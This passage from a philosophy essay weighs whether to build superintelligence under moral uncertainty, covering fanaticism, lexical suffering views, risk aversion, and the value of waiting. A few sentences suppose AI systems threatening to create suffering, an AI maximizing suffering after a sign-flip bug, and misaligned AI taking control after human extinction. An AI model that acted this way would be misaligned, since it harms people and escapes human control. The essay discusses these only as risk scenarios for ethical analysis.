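As we saw earlier, if Ben's theories agree on the value of happiness, he should forgo superintelligence when his credence in the weighted view is above (R − 1)/(*w* − 1). Nothing limits how large *w* can be. Suppose the only alternative is building now, so R is 10. A weight of a million then puts the threshold at 9 in a million, and a weight of a billion puts it at 9 in a billion. So Ben should forgo superintelligence even if he is 99.999999 percent sure that suffering doesn't count a billion times as much as happiness. Adding the safeguarded option only makes the thresholds about nine times higher.

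On a lexical view, *w* is in effect infinite and the threshold is zero. The probability of the suffering also stops mattering. A one-in-a-trillion credence in the view, combined with a one-in-a-trillion chance of adding one life of torture, would outweigh any amount of happiness. But this view favors building superintelligence if that would prevent more torture than it caused, so the same tiny credence could also oblige Ben to build it.

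If his theories agree on the badness of suffering instead, the threshold is (1 − 1/R)/(1 − 1/*w*). As *w* grows, this falls toward 1 − 1/R but never below it. That limit is 90 percent if the only alternative is building now, and almost 99 percent if he could also build later with safeguards. Even an absolute view, on which happiness has no value, doesn't lower these figures. Tiny credences are therefore a problem for Ben only if he matches the theories on happiness, or nearly so. Unfortunately, that is the natural match for someone who came to take lexical views seriously by thinking about torture.

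He could also represent lexical views differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses giving each option two scores, one for breaking an absolute rule and one for everything else, with the second used only to break ties. It calls this approach implausibly fanatical. The alternative uses ordinary numbers but limits the value on one side. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, then no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a risk of up to 10 percent of killing one can be acceptable.

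Ben could treat suffering the same way. Suppose happiness can never be worth more than 100, and a future of mass torture is worth −10,000. No amount of happiness could then justify mass torture that was sure to happen, but building superintelligence would be acceptable if it had less than about a 1 percent chance of leading to mass torture and otherwise led to near-perfect happiness. This seems closer to what most people with lexical intuitions believe, since they drive cars and have children. But the ceiling on happiness, as we saw, makes very large futures hard to justify.

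### Equally steep views on the other side

Someone could also hold that bliss is so valuable that hardly any suffering could outweigh it. Suppose Ben gives a credence of *r* to a view on which a unit of happiness counts *b* times as much as a unit of suffering, and this view agrees with classical utilitarianism about suffering. If he matches the suffering-focused view on happiness, forgoing superintelligence wins when

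[1 + *q*(*w* − 1)] / [1 + *r*(*b* − 1)] > R.

If *q* and *r* are both one in a million, and *w* and *b* are both a billion, the left side is 1 and he should build. If *w* is 100 billion instead, the left side is about 100 and he should forgo superintelligence, even with safeguards available. In both cases he is 99.9998 percent confident in classical utilitarianism, but the decision depends entirely on which of the two views he gives a one-in-a-million credence has the larger number.

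Infinite weights are worse, because building superintelligence then has an infinitely good side and an infinitely bad side, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Baker points out that nearly every option has some chance of being infinitely right and some of being infinitely wrong, so Ben could not decide anything by maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

One repair is to subtract each option's chance of infinite bad from its chance of infinite good and choose the option with the largest result. Baker finds this intolerable because it ignores everything finite. Ben might have to accept near-certain, enormous misery to improve his odds of an infinite reward very slightly, even if he could instead be certain of an astronomical amount of finite happiness.

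Another repair uses surreal numbers, a system for adding, subtracting and comparing infinite quantities. If both extreme views have the same infinite stakes, Ben should build when *r* × H is greater than *q* × S. With R at 10, that means his credence in the bliss view must be more than a tenth of his credence in the lexical view. He shouldn't trust the answer this gives him, because both credences could be one in a trillion, and nobody can tell whether a credence that small should be ten times smaller.

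### Are suffering risks tiny probabilities?

Anna's problem arises only if the probability of astronomical suffering is tiny. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives two general reasons to think it is. Nobody has direct evidence of suffering on that scale, and most intelligent agents will want to shape the future for purposes other than making anyone suffer.

Its reasons on the other side are precedents for particular ways things could go wrong. Slaveholders caused immense suffering in pursuit of cheap labor because they gave their victims so little moral consideration, and a future civilization might treat digital workers the same way. The vengeful ruler mentioned earlier isn't far-fetched, since many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires. AI systems with conflicting goals might threaten to create suffering, and sometimes carry out the threats, even if none of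 them wanted suffering for its own sake.

Training could also almost succeed and then go wrong at the last step. A bug at OpenAI once caused training to reward a language model for text that people rated poorly, instead of penalizing it. Nobody was hurt, and the result was far from an astronomical disaster. But if an AI tracks suffering closely in order to prevent it, a single reversed sign may be enough to make it maximize suffering instead, which isn't true of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

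These considerations don't establish a specific probability. But a chance of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand is much easier to defend than one in a billion billion, which would require extraordinary confidence about a technology nobody has built. People don't usually consider it fanatical to buy insurance or wear a seat belt against a risk of one in ten thousand.

Who is choosing also matters. If humanity as a whole decides whether to build superintelligence, its decision is likely to make a difference. But a donor who gives a thousand dollars to a campaign has only a tiny chance of changing what humanity does, whether the donor wants superintelligence or wants to ban it.

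The classical utilitarian case for building superintelligence relies on astronomical stakes too. Curing everyone alive today would do great good, but its value is negligible compared with that of a galaxy full of happy minds for billions of years. Someone who dismisses s-risks because they involve speculation about digital minds and space settlement has to be equally skeptical about this future happiness. The argument about people's motives suggests that the happiness is more likely than the suffering, but it doesn't justify leaving the suffering out of the calculation.

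### Putting a limit on the stakes

MacAskill and colleagues accept that fanaticism is a serious problem for expected choiceworthiness, but say that it isn't specific to moral uncertainty. It also arises with ordinary gambles, and they argue that whatever solves it for those should also work for moral uncertainty. Baker argues that the proposed solutions don't transfer so easily.

The most obvious response is that moral value has a limit, so no theory can put unlimited stakes on a choice. But classical utilitarianism and many other views that people take seriously have no such limit. Baker borrows an argument from the philosopher Bradley Monton that we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that each of them matters as much as those already counted. Ben may find a bounded theory more plausible, but the unbounded theories on his list would still dominate the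 average.

Ben could instead keep the theories as they are and limit his own response to them. Baker considers running each score *x* through the curve 100 × tanh(*x*/100), which is nearly a straight line for scores near zero and always stays between −100 and 100. Ben would then average the results. Here is what happens to the three options if he matches his theories on happiness.

| Option | Classical utilitarianism | Suffering weighed 1,000 to 1 |
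|---|---|---|
| Build now | 71.6 | −100 |
| Build later with safeguards | 65.8 | −100 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 |

A tiny credence can no longer decide the matter. Ben should forgo superintelligence if his credence in the weighted view is above 42 percent, and a larger *w* would hardly change that figure. But at any lower credence he should now build immediately, even though safeguards would prevent nine tenths of the suffering. That reduction doesn't affect his choice because both ways of building are already at the bottom of the curve. A method is hard to take seriously if it implies that someone with a 40 percent credence in a suffering-focused view shouldn't bother with safeguards. Wider limits would fix this example, but the problem would return if the future were larger.

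Baker also objects that Ben may be unsure whether to use the curve at all. If he gives some credence to plain averaging and some to the curved version, he has to weigh the two rules against each other. Much more is at stake under plain averaging whenever one of his theories is extreme, so the fanaticism returns when he weighs the rules. Baker mentions a possible escape, that people ought to follow the correct decision rule whether or not they know which it is. That seems an odd position for someone who thinks moral doubt should affect our choices.

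### Ignoring what is very unlikely

Another remedy is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the simple version of this doesn't make sense, because the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose there are a thousand different ways for superintelligence to cause a catastrophe, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, and Anna ignores anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. She ignores them all if she considers them one at a time, but if she groups them together as "catastrophe", the chance is about 1 percent and she has to count it.

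Beckstead and Thomas fix this by applying the threshold to a range of results together. For each option, Anna would find the chance of a result at least as bad as a given one. If that chance is below the threshold, she would ignore the result except to break ties. She would do the same for unusually good results. Her choice would no longer depend on the number of descriptions, but it would still depend on the threshold. Suppose building adds 100 units of happiness, and its only drawback is a small chance of a million units of suffering. With her weight of 10, Anna would normally forgo superintelligence if that chance were above 1 in 100,000. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, she would build at a chance of 0.99 in 10,000, although the weighted expected suffering she ignores is almost ten times the happiness. If a new forecast raised the chance to 1.01 in 10,000, she would switch to a permanent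 ban.

Baker lists other objections to this kind of discounting. It makes a gamble that almost certainly wins a penny but carries a tiny chance of doom look as good as a free penny. People who discount may also have to accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off, or else prefer an option that is never better than the alternative and is worse in some cases.

Whether ignoring small probabilities favors building superintelligence depends largely on which outcomes fall below the threshold. Suppose the one unit of suffering in the safeguarded option is a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 units, and the happiness is fairly likely. If Anna ignores chances below 1 in 1,000, she leaves out the suffering and should build, as should anyone else who gives suffering a finite weight. But if the 80 units of happiness also come from a 1-in-10,000 chance of a galactic utopia, she leaves them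 out too, and her choice depends on the ordinary effects on people alive in the next few decades. Ignoring small probabilities therefore helps one side only if its supporters can show that the other side's hopes or fears are too improbable to count and their own are not.

### Ruling out what we know to be false

Some philosophers think that when we make a decision, we can ignore anything we know to be false, even if we can't give it a probability of exactly zero. The standard example is Pascal's mugger, a stranger who promises astronomical benefits in return for your wallet. On this view, you can ignore his promise and keep your wallet because you know he is lying.

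Baker accepts this for muggers, but denies that we know every high-stakes moral theory is false. Serious philosophers, including Kant, have defended absolute prohibitions. Baker adds that we can't use the usual tests of a moral theory to distinguish it from its amplified versions, which differ only in how much is at stake, because they all give the same verdicts for the same reasons.

His other argument concerns margins of error. If you glance at a hall with exactly fifty people in it and judge that it holds at least fifty, you don't know it, because you could easily have made the same judgment about forty-nine. Similarly, if Ben says that a theory is false because its stakes are just above the level he calls fanatical, he doesn't know it, because he would have said the same about a theory with stakes just below that level. This proves less than Baker needs, because people can still know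 that some theories are far above the level, even if its boundary is vague, like the one for baldness.

Suppose, then, that Ben knows that suffering counts at most a million times as much as happiness. If his theories agree on happiness and building now is the only alternative, he may still have to forgo superintelligence at a credence of 9 in a million. The remedy only raises the threshold from zero to a level that is nearly as alarming. It doesn't help Anna, since nobody knows that a future with superintelligence won't contain vast suffering, or that it won't contain vast happiness.

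Ben could take a gentler approach and give weights less credence the more extreme they are. Suppose he gives 10 percent to a weight of 10, 0.1 percent to a weight of 100, 0.001 percent to a weight of 1,000, and so on, dividing by 100 each time, with the rest on classical utilitarianism. If these views agree on the value of happiness, his effective weight is only about 2, and he should build. If he divides by 10 each time instead, each further view adds almost 1 to his effective weight. Ten such views are enough to make forgoing better than building now, and eighty make it better than building later.

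This is probably Ben's most sensible response to finite weights, and it doesn't require him to change his decision rule. But Baker's comparison with amplified theories raises the question of why he should divide by 100 rather than 10. And any fixed credence in a lexical view, however small, still has infinite weight if Ben matches it on happiness.

Baker concludes that expected choiceworthiness looks much worse than its rivals, because variance normalization avoids fanaticism only by ignoring real differences in stakes. Someone who follows their favorite theory or convenes a moral parliament doesn't multiply credences by stakes. This is a fair objection to expected choiceworthiness, although bargaining can be almost as fanatical if the default outcome is bad enough.

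### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

Perhaps Ben and Anna should accept fanaticism. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) states the principle in both directions: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse, and for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better. This sounds absurd, but Beckstead and Thomas give a simple proof that the alternatives are also hard to accept.

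In their story, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you 10 years with a probability of 99.9 percent. That seems a good deal. He then offers 100 years with a probability only a tenth of a percent lower, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

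The same argument applies to suffering. A 99.9 percent chance of ten units of suffering seems worse than one unit for certain, and a 99.8 percent chance of 100 units seems worse still. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of an unimaginable amount of suffering is worse than one unit for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call this conclusion reckless. To avoid it without giving up transitivity, a person has to be timid, which means accepting that at some step a tiny reduction in the chance of a disaster makes up for any increase in its size. That is very hard to believe, and Beckstead and Thomas think it is even less plausible for suffering than for happiness.

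*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that accepting fanaticism is better than accepting what we would need to avoid it. Among other things, our rankings of options would have to depend on distant events that we can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. The curve with limits of ±100 shows why this matters for superintelligence. Suppose the animals that lived before humans suffered so much that the world's history already scores −300 before we apply the curve. Another 9,900 units of suffering would then lower the result by only about half a point. If fossils showed that dinosaurs had felt less pain than we thought, the same future catastrophe could become almost two hundred times as important, even though a decision about superintelligence shouldn't depend on how dinosaurs felt.

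Another drawback, according to Wilkinson, is that people who avoid fanaticism must sometimes reject a ranking of options that they know they would accept if they learned more. They could know that they would choose the gamble whatever the answer to some question about the distant past, yet still have to reject it while they don't know the answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related argument, based on what is better for each person, that we can adapt to suffering. Imagine a million people and two plans. Under the first, a lottery will certainly pick one of them to suffer terribly for an hour. Under the second, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them will suffer terribly for slightly more than an hour. Each person is equally likely to suffer under either plan but would suffer for slightly longer under the second, so everyone should prefer the first. If a plan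 that is worse for everybody is worse overall, the tiny chance of a million victims is worse than one certain victim. The same argument works for any number of people.

This is a good reason not to dismiss unlikely catastrophes. It applies less well to superintelligence, because most of the possible victims would not exist if nobody built it, so we can't ask which plan each of them would prefer. It also relies on adding up harms across people, which someone who thinks total value has a ceiling would reject.

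### What it costs to accept it

Recklessness also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must regard some gambles as better than every one of their possible results. The best-known example is the St. Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite, so a reckless person would trade any prize they won for another chance to play.

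Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity. If a large enough finite reward can always justify pursuing a tiny chance of success, an infinite reward can justify pursuing any chance above zero. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could create a utopia but spend nearly everything on research into infinite value. They keep going because they are almost, but not completely, certain that infinite value is impossible.

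In practice the obsession might do little harm to an optimist, since a flourishing civilization is probably best placed to enjoy ordinary happiness and to discover infinite happiness if it exists. But the same powerful civilization might also be best placed to create infinite suffering, so someone focused on suffering might have to oppose superintelligence because of a possibility that no safeguard could fully exclude.

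Adopting a timid theory is not enough to escape these problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that if a person uses expected utility to handle moral uncertainty, and never rejects an option that all their theories prefer, any credence in a reckless theory makes their preferences reckless. The proof uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the person's values must be a weighted sum of their theories' values. If one theory's values have no limit, neither does the sum, however small that theory's positive weight. The proof doesn't require comparing values across theories.

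This result has limited implications for superintelligence. All Ben's theories agree that more suffering is worse, so he has to be reckless about gambles that involve only suffering. But his theories disagree about futures with both happiness and suffering, so his judgment of those futures depends on how large the weights are, not just on whether they are positive. If he matches his theories on suffering and has a 1 percent credence in the steeper one, he still favors building.

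### When there is no expected value

All the thresholds so far assume that H and S are finite. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected value of the future may not exist, even if every possible future is finite.

Wilkinson imagines that our descendants settle places so far apart that, as the universe expands, nothing that happens in one can affect the others. Each settlement may die out or found new ones. The more there are, the less likely they are to all die out, so there is a small chance that the total becomes enormous. Nobody knows whether life in them would be good or bad on average. He approximates the result with a distribution he calls the Aquila game. Among very large futures, one that is a hundred times larger is only about ten times less likely, so larger futures always contribute more to the average. Expected happiness and expected suffering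 are therefore both infinite, and the difference between them is undefined.

Under the model, expected value is still undefined if good futures are more likely than bad ones. Even if Anna doubts the model, any credence in it above zero makes the expected value of all her options undefined, because an average with an undefined part is itself undefined. That includes forgoing superintelligence, since humanity might still spread through space without it. Wilkinson considers it absurd to conclude that no option is ever better than any other. Plain expected value is the rule that lets a one-in-a-billion credence in a single speculative model have this effect, so calling the argument fanatical is an objection to that rule.

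One response is to become risk-averse. Wilkinson prefers to stay risk-neutral and extend expected value theory with a stronger principle that can compare such distributions. He shows that several existing extensions fail on the Aquila game, but a strong enough one can handle it.

A simple calculation of our own shows how much the choice of extension could matter. Suppose that if humanity builds superintelligence, the future will be either entirely happy or entirely miserable, and that enormous happy futures are five times as likely as equally large miserable ones. To get finite numbers, Anna could ignore everything beyond some maximum size, then raise that maximum. If she limits the amounts of happiness and suffering, R approaches 5, which is below her weight of 10, so she should forgo superintelligence. If she instead limits the value of the future after applying her weight, she cuts off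 miserable futures at a tenth of the size of happy ones. Her weight then has the effect of only about 3.2, the square root of 10, which is below 5, so she should build, even though her values and forecast are the same.

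## Risk aversion as another source of extra weight on bad outcomes

Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally can still prefer to forgo superintelligence if they are averse to risk. Dana is certain of classical utilitarianism, but she dislikes gambling with other people's lives. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao gives a good test of this attitude. A deadly disease has infected 1,000 people, and you can either save 400 of them for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving them all. The gamble saves 500 people on average, but Dana, like many people, would save the 400.

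Some philosophers think public policy should be cautious in a similar way. Buchak argues in *Weighing the risks of climate change* that climate policy should put more weight on the worse possible consequences, while still giving some weight to the better ones.

### Bending the probabilities

Buchak's general theory of such choices, risk-weighted expected utility, lets a person care about where an outcome ranks among the possibilities as well as how likely it is. Suppose an option has *n* possible outcomes with values *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, listed from worst to best. In the version that Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out, its value is

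*u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

Here *P*₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as the second-worst outcome, *P*₃ the probability of doing at least as well as the third-worst, and so on. The risk function *r* turns each probability into a number between 0 and 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50 percent chance of doing better counts as only 25 percent, so the person is risk-averse.

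Building superintelligence now had an expected value of 90 under classical utilitarianism. Suppose that value comes from an 80 percent chance of +125, a 10 percent chance of 0 and a 10 percent chance of −100. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², Dana starts from the worst outcome, −100. She has a 90 percent chance of getting at least 100 more than that, which counts as 0.81 and adds 81. She has an 80 percent chance of gaining another 125, which counts as 0.64 and adds 80. Building therefore scores 61, so she should still prefer it to forgoing.

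Suppose the safeguarded option's 80 units of expected happiness and 1 of expected suffering come from an 80 percent chance of +100, a 19 percent chance of 0 and a 1 percent chance of −100. The table shows both scores when *r*(*p*) is *p* raised to different powers.

| Exponent | Build now | Build later with safeguards | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 79 | 0 |
| 2 | 61 | 62 | 0 |
| 3 | 37 | 48 | 0 |
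| 5 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| 10 | −52 | 1 | 0 |

The value of building now falls to zero only at an exponent of about 5. That is extreme risk aversion: someone with that exponent would rather save 4 people for certain than take a 50 percent chance of saving 100. If Dana can wait for safeguards, she forgoes superintelligence only at an exponent above 10, but an exponent of about 1.9 is enough to make her wait.

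When Dana compares building now with forgoing, an exponent of 2 has the same effect as giving suffering a weight of about 2.4, and an exponent of 5 has the effect of a weight of 10. But risk aversion and extra weight on suffering lead to different judgments in other cases. If a future were certain to contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, Dana would value it at 90 whatever her exponent, while Anna, with her weight of 10, would value it at zero. If nobody could suffer, Anna would take a 50 percent chance of 100 units of happiness over 49 for certain, but Dana would take the 49. Risk aversion also differs from putting a ceiling on value, because it adjusts the probabilities and not the values, so making every outcome a thousand times larger wouldn't change Dana's choice.

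### A risk-averse case for extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) uses the theory to reach an alarming conclusion. Longtermists think our most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and that this future is good. Pettigrew grants them a simple form of classical utilitarianism that counts only human pleasure and pain, and considers four possible futures, measuring their value in years of life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure.

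| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness for 10 billion people at a time | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| A billion years of misery for 10 billion people at a time | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

A donor can do nothing, give to a charity that makes extinction less likely, or give to one that works toward a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Either charity would change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures would rise or fall in proportion. Giving to the first charity is clearly best by expected value, since it adds about a billion units. But if *r*(*p*) is *p* to the power of 1.5 or more, the ranking reverses, and the donor should give to the charity that works to end humanity.

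An exponent of 1.5 is fairly mild. A birdwatcher with that exponent would rather see 36 new species for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The exponent has such a large effect here because the long happy future is so unlikely. Its 1-in-100,000 chance counts as only about 1 in 32 million, while the long miserable future's 1-in-10-million chance counts as about 1 in 7 million. The donor therefore acts as if suffering counted more than 400 times as much as happiness.

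The result holds for any starting probability of extinction, but other changes can reverse it. At an exponent of 1.5, Pettigrew finds that preventing extinction is again the better choice if art, science and other achievements make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It is also the better choice if both charities spend enough of the money on improving whatever future occurs, though a more risk-averse donor would need a larger improvement.

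Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction and remains neutral on what we should conclude from the argument. Many readers will think its conclusion is so clearly wrong that they will reject either the theory of value or the claim that only consequences matter. Others may reject the risk function.

### From extinction to forgoing a technology

Relinquishment kills nobody, so a person can reject Pettigrew's conclusion on moral grounds and still be too risk-averse to build superintelligence. Pettigrew's mathematical point, that mild risk aversion can outweigh a large advantage in expected value, still applies to relinquishment.

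How far this argument carries over depends on how likely a very good future is. In Pettigrew's model, the long happy future adds 100 times as much expected value as the long miserable one subtracts. Yet Mogensen (2023) calculates in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that an exponent of about 1.38 is enough to make extinction preferable to survival. In Dana's example, the ratio is only 10, but she needs an exponent of about 5 to forgo superintelligence because she thinks a very good future is 80 percent likely. So a risk-averse person can't decide from R alone. Someone whose hopes for superintelligence depend on a small chance of a near-perfect future should be much more worried by this argument than someone who expects an ordinary good outcome.

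Forgoing superintelligence is also less safe than extinction is in the model, because a ban doesn't rule out a long miserable human future. Pettigrew suggests that such a future might come about if a small oligarchy enslaved everyone else, and an oligarchy might manage that with weaker technology. Suppose the world without superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of −100 and is otherwise worth 0. At an exponent of 5, forgoing would then score −23, which is worse than building now. The exponent Dana needs to prefer forgoing rises to about 7.6.

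Mogensen argues that even extinction isn't a safe option. Wild animals would live on, and if misaligned AI killed everyone, it might go on to control our part of the universe. Our own values are at least easier to predict than those of such an AI. The risk of a misaligned AI taking control is a reason to forgo superintelligence, because forgoing it would keep humans in control.

A more technical objection is that risk aversion has less effect when people are also uncertain about things they can't change. Suppose the rest of the universe has a 20 percent chance of being worth −1,000, a 60 percent chance of 0 and a 20 percent chance of +1,000, whatever Dana does. If she applies the formula to the total, both options are gambles. At an exponent of 5, building now beats forgoing by about 59, whereas the two were level before. Mogensen finds the same effect in Pettigrew's model. If there is a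 20 percent chance of vast happiness elsewhere, worth +10²⁵ units, and a 20 percent chance of vast suffering, worth −10²⁵, survival beats extinction even at an exponent of 21.

This is a strong objection for anyone who applies the formula to the value of the whole universe. But applying it that way would again make the decision depend on how aliens are doing, as it did on one of the diminishing-value views. Dana could count only the value her choice affects, but she would then need a reason to ignore the rest, since as a classical utilitarian she cares about all of it.

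### Whether morality permits risk aversion

Pettigrew's main argument for risk aversion is that utilitarianism ranks outcomes but doesn't settle how to choose when people don't know which outcome will follow. If it is rational to be cautious about one's own happiness, utilitarianism alone gives no reason to think it wrong to be cautious about everyone's.

Many people's choices do fit Buchak's theory better than expected utility theory. In the Allais paradox, people tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. As Mogensen explains, someone who values gambles at their expected utility seemingly can't have both preferences, but a risk-averse person can. This is evidence about how people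 choose, but they might be making a mistake.

Zhao argues that nearly everyone should maximize expected value in moral decisions, because each decision belongs to a long series. If people faced the disease case 100 times, always gambling would have about a 97 percent chance of saving more lives than always playing safe. Real decisions aren't identical, but Zhao argues that over a long enough series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. If our preferences about the series should guide each choice, we should follow that policy every time.

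The argument works well for a donor who makes many grants or a health service that treats many patients, but it is much weaker for superintelligence. If one decision has far higher stakes than all the others together, good luck in the others can't make up for a disaster in that one. Zhao also sets aside cases in which an option would violate a moral rule, such as a rule against actively imposing risks on people, and many opponents of superintelligence think building it would break that rule.

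Mogensen offers an argument for risk neutrality based on uncertainty about decision theory. Dana may be unsure whether rationality requires her to be risk-neutral or allows a range of attitudes. Risk neutrality is rational in both cases, and risk aversion only in the second, so being risk-neutral avoids the chance of being irrational. As Mogensen acknowledges, she could reply that if Buchak is right, rationality may require people to follow whatever attitude to risk they actually have, which would make risk neutrality irrational for a risk-averse person.

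Suppose instead that Dana is evenly split between thinking she must be risk-neutral and thinking she must use some risk-averse function. She could then average the two scores. If the risk-averse function is *r*(*p*) = *p*², the average score for building now is about 76. It falls to zero only if the exponent is raised to about 23, which is close to considering only the worst case.

### Other people's attitudes to risk

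Superintelligence would affect everyone, so it may seem wrong for Dana to impose her own attitude to risk on them. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together, whose leader has to decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would go on and three would turn back, and they disagree only because their attitudes to risk differ. He thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that when a choice could harm people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Since most people are risk-averse, even a risk-neutral person would then have to make cautious decisions about humanity's future.

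Buchak proposes a stricter rule. When we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Mogensen reports her suggestion that the limit of reasonable caution is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. In Dana's example, building now would score 46 and building later with safeguards 54, so even this rule would support building.

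Mogensen doubts that respect for other people's attitudes can support a utilitarian argument. An example from Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper, shows the problem. Asa and Bea can each have 2 units of happiness for certain, or we can toss a coin that gives one of them 5 and the other nothing. Both are risk-averse and want the certain 2. But the coin toss always produces 5 in total and the safe option only 4, so a utilitarian would choose the coin toss at any level of risk aversion, even though neither of them wants it.

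In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew answers that we owe the people affected a justification for our attitude to risk, but not for our final choice. Asa and Bea each care about their own happiness, while the utilitarian cares about the total, so it isn't surprising that they disagree with the utilitarian. Mogensen replies that this would be a poor excuse to offer Asa and Bea, because the utilitarian would have made the same choice whatever their attitudes were. Mogensen has the stronger argument. If we use people's attitudes out of respect for them, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also respect what they both want.

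Mogensen points out that we can avoid the problem only for people who will exist whatever happens. For them, we could work out how good each option is for each person, given that person's attitude to risk, and then add up the results. Someone who never exists has no level of happiness, not even zero, so we can't say how good a gamble is for a person who exists in only some of its outcomes. Most of the minds in a vast future with superintelligence would exist in only some outcomes.

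Respect for people's attitudes to risk therefore applies mainly to those already alive. It still matters, since they could lose their lives or be cured of their diseases. But it can't make a small chance of astronomical suffering among future minds a decisive reason to forgo superintelligence.

### Risk aversion about which moral theory is true

Ben could also be risk-averse about his moral doubts by treating his credences as the probabilities in Buchak's formula. Zhao quotes the philosopher Rosenthal's argument that it can be reckless to risk doing something morally horrific, even if the act is just as likely to be extremely good. If caution about facts is reasonable, and moral doubt should be treated like any other doubt, it is hard to see why Ben shouldn't be cautious about both.

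Suppose he applies *r*(*p*) = *p*² to his credences, still values each option at its expected value under each theory, and assigns forgoing superintelligence a value of 0 under both. The table shows how confident he must be in the view that weighs suffering 1,000 to 1 before he should forgo superintelligence.

| Options | How Ben matches the theories | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
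| Build now or forgo | On happiness | 0.9% | 0.45% |
| All three | On happiness | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Build now or forgo | On suffering | 90% | 68% |
| All three | On suffering | 98.8% | 89% |

Risk aversion lowers every threshold, but much less than switching from one match to the other does. It also doesn't protect Ben from fanaticism. Baker points out that a theory with high enough stakes can still dominate unless the risk function treats very small probabilities as zero.

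Ben also faces a difficulty that Dana doesn't. To use the formula, he has to rank outcomes from worst to best across both theories, so he needs to know how good each option is on a common scale, not just the differences between options. If he scores forgoing as 0 on both theories, it looks perfectly safe. He could instead score the better option on each theory as 0 and count the other as a loss, so that forgoing scores −90 if classical utilitarianism is true.

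This doesn't affect a risk-neutral person, because every difference between options stays the same, but it matters a great deal if Ben is risk-averse. If he matches the theories on suffering and can only build now or forgo, his threshold becomes 94 percent instead of 68 percent. That is above the risk-neutral threshold of 90 percent, so risk aversion would make him less willing to forgo superintelligence, because the outcome he most wants to avoid is losing a flourishing future.

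## Delaying the decision to learn more about ethics

So far Ben has had to choose using his current credences. If he waited, philosophers might find a decisive argument for one of his theories, and he would no longer have to average them. A choice has option value if it leaves other choices open until people know more. Building superintelligence now has little option value, because nobody could easily undo the result. A permanent ban also has little, because it would bind later generations even if they learned that classical utilitarianism was right.

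Philosophers have mostly made this argument about human extinction. Rozendal quotes Bostrom, who thinks that if we are deeply unsure of our ultimate aims, we should preserve and ideally improve humanity's ability to recognize what is valuable and steer toward it. MacAskill likewise wrote that if humanity survives, it can always let itself die out later. The argument for delaying superintelligence is similar, because people who wait can still build it later, but once it is built they can no longer choose to wait.

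### What waiting is worth

Suppose that building now and forgoing are the only permanent choices, that Ben's theories agree on the badness of suffering, and that he has 95 percent credence in the view that weighs suffering 1,000 to 1. Building now is worth 90 under classical utilitarianism and −9.9 on the weighted view, which averages to about −4.9 when weighted by his credences. If he has to choose today, he should forgo superintelligence.

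Now suppose humanity could wait until people discovered which theory was right. The delay would cost a tenth of the classical value, so building afterward would be worth 81 under classical utilitarianism and still about −9.9 on the weighted view. There is a 5 percent chance that the inquiry favors classical utilitarianism and humanity builds, which contributes 0.05 × 81, or 4.05. There is a 95 percent chance that it favors the weighted view. If people obey that finding, nobody builds and the result is 0, but if they ignore it, the result is −9.9. Let *p* be the chance that they obey. Waiting is then worth

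4.05 − 0.95 × 9.9 × (1 − *p*).

Waiting is better than permanently forgoing superintelligence if *p* is above about 57 percent. The amount of value lost by waiting hardly affects this threshold. If waiting reduced the classical value by only 1 percent, *p* would still have to be above 53 percent.

The answer depends much more on Ben's credence in the weighted view.

| Credence in the weighted view | Best choice without waiting | Waiting is better if *p* is above |
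|---|---|---|
| 50% | Build now | 91% |
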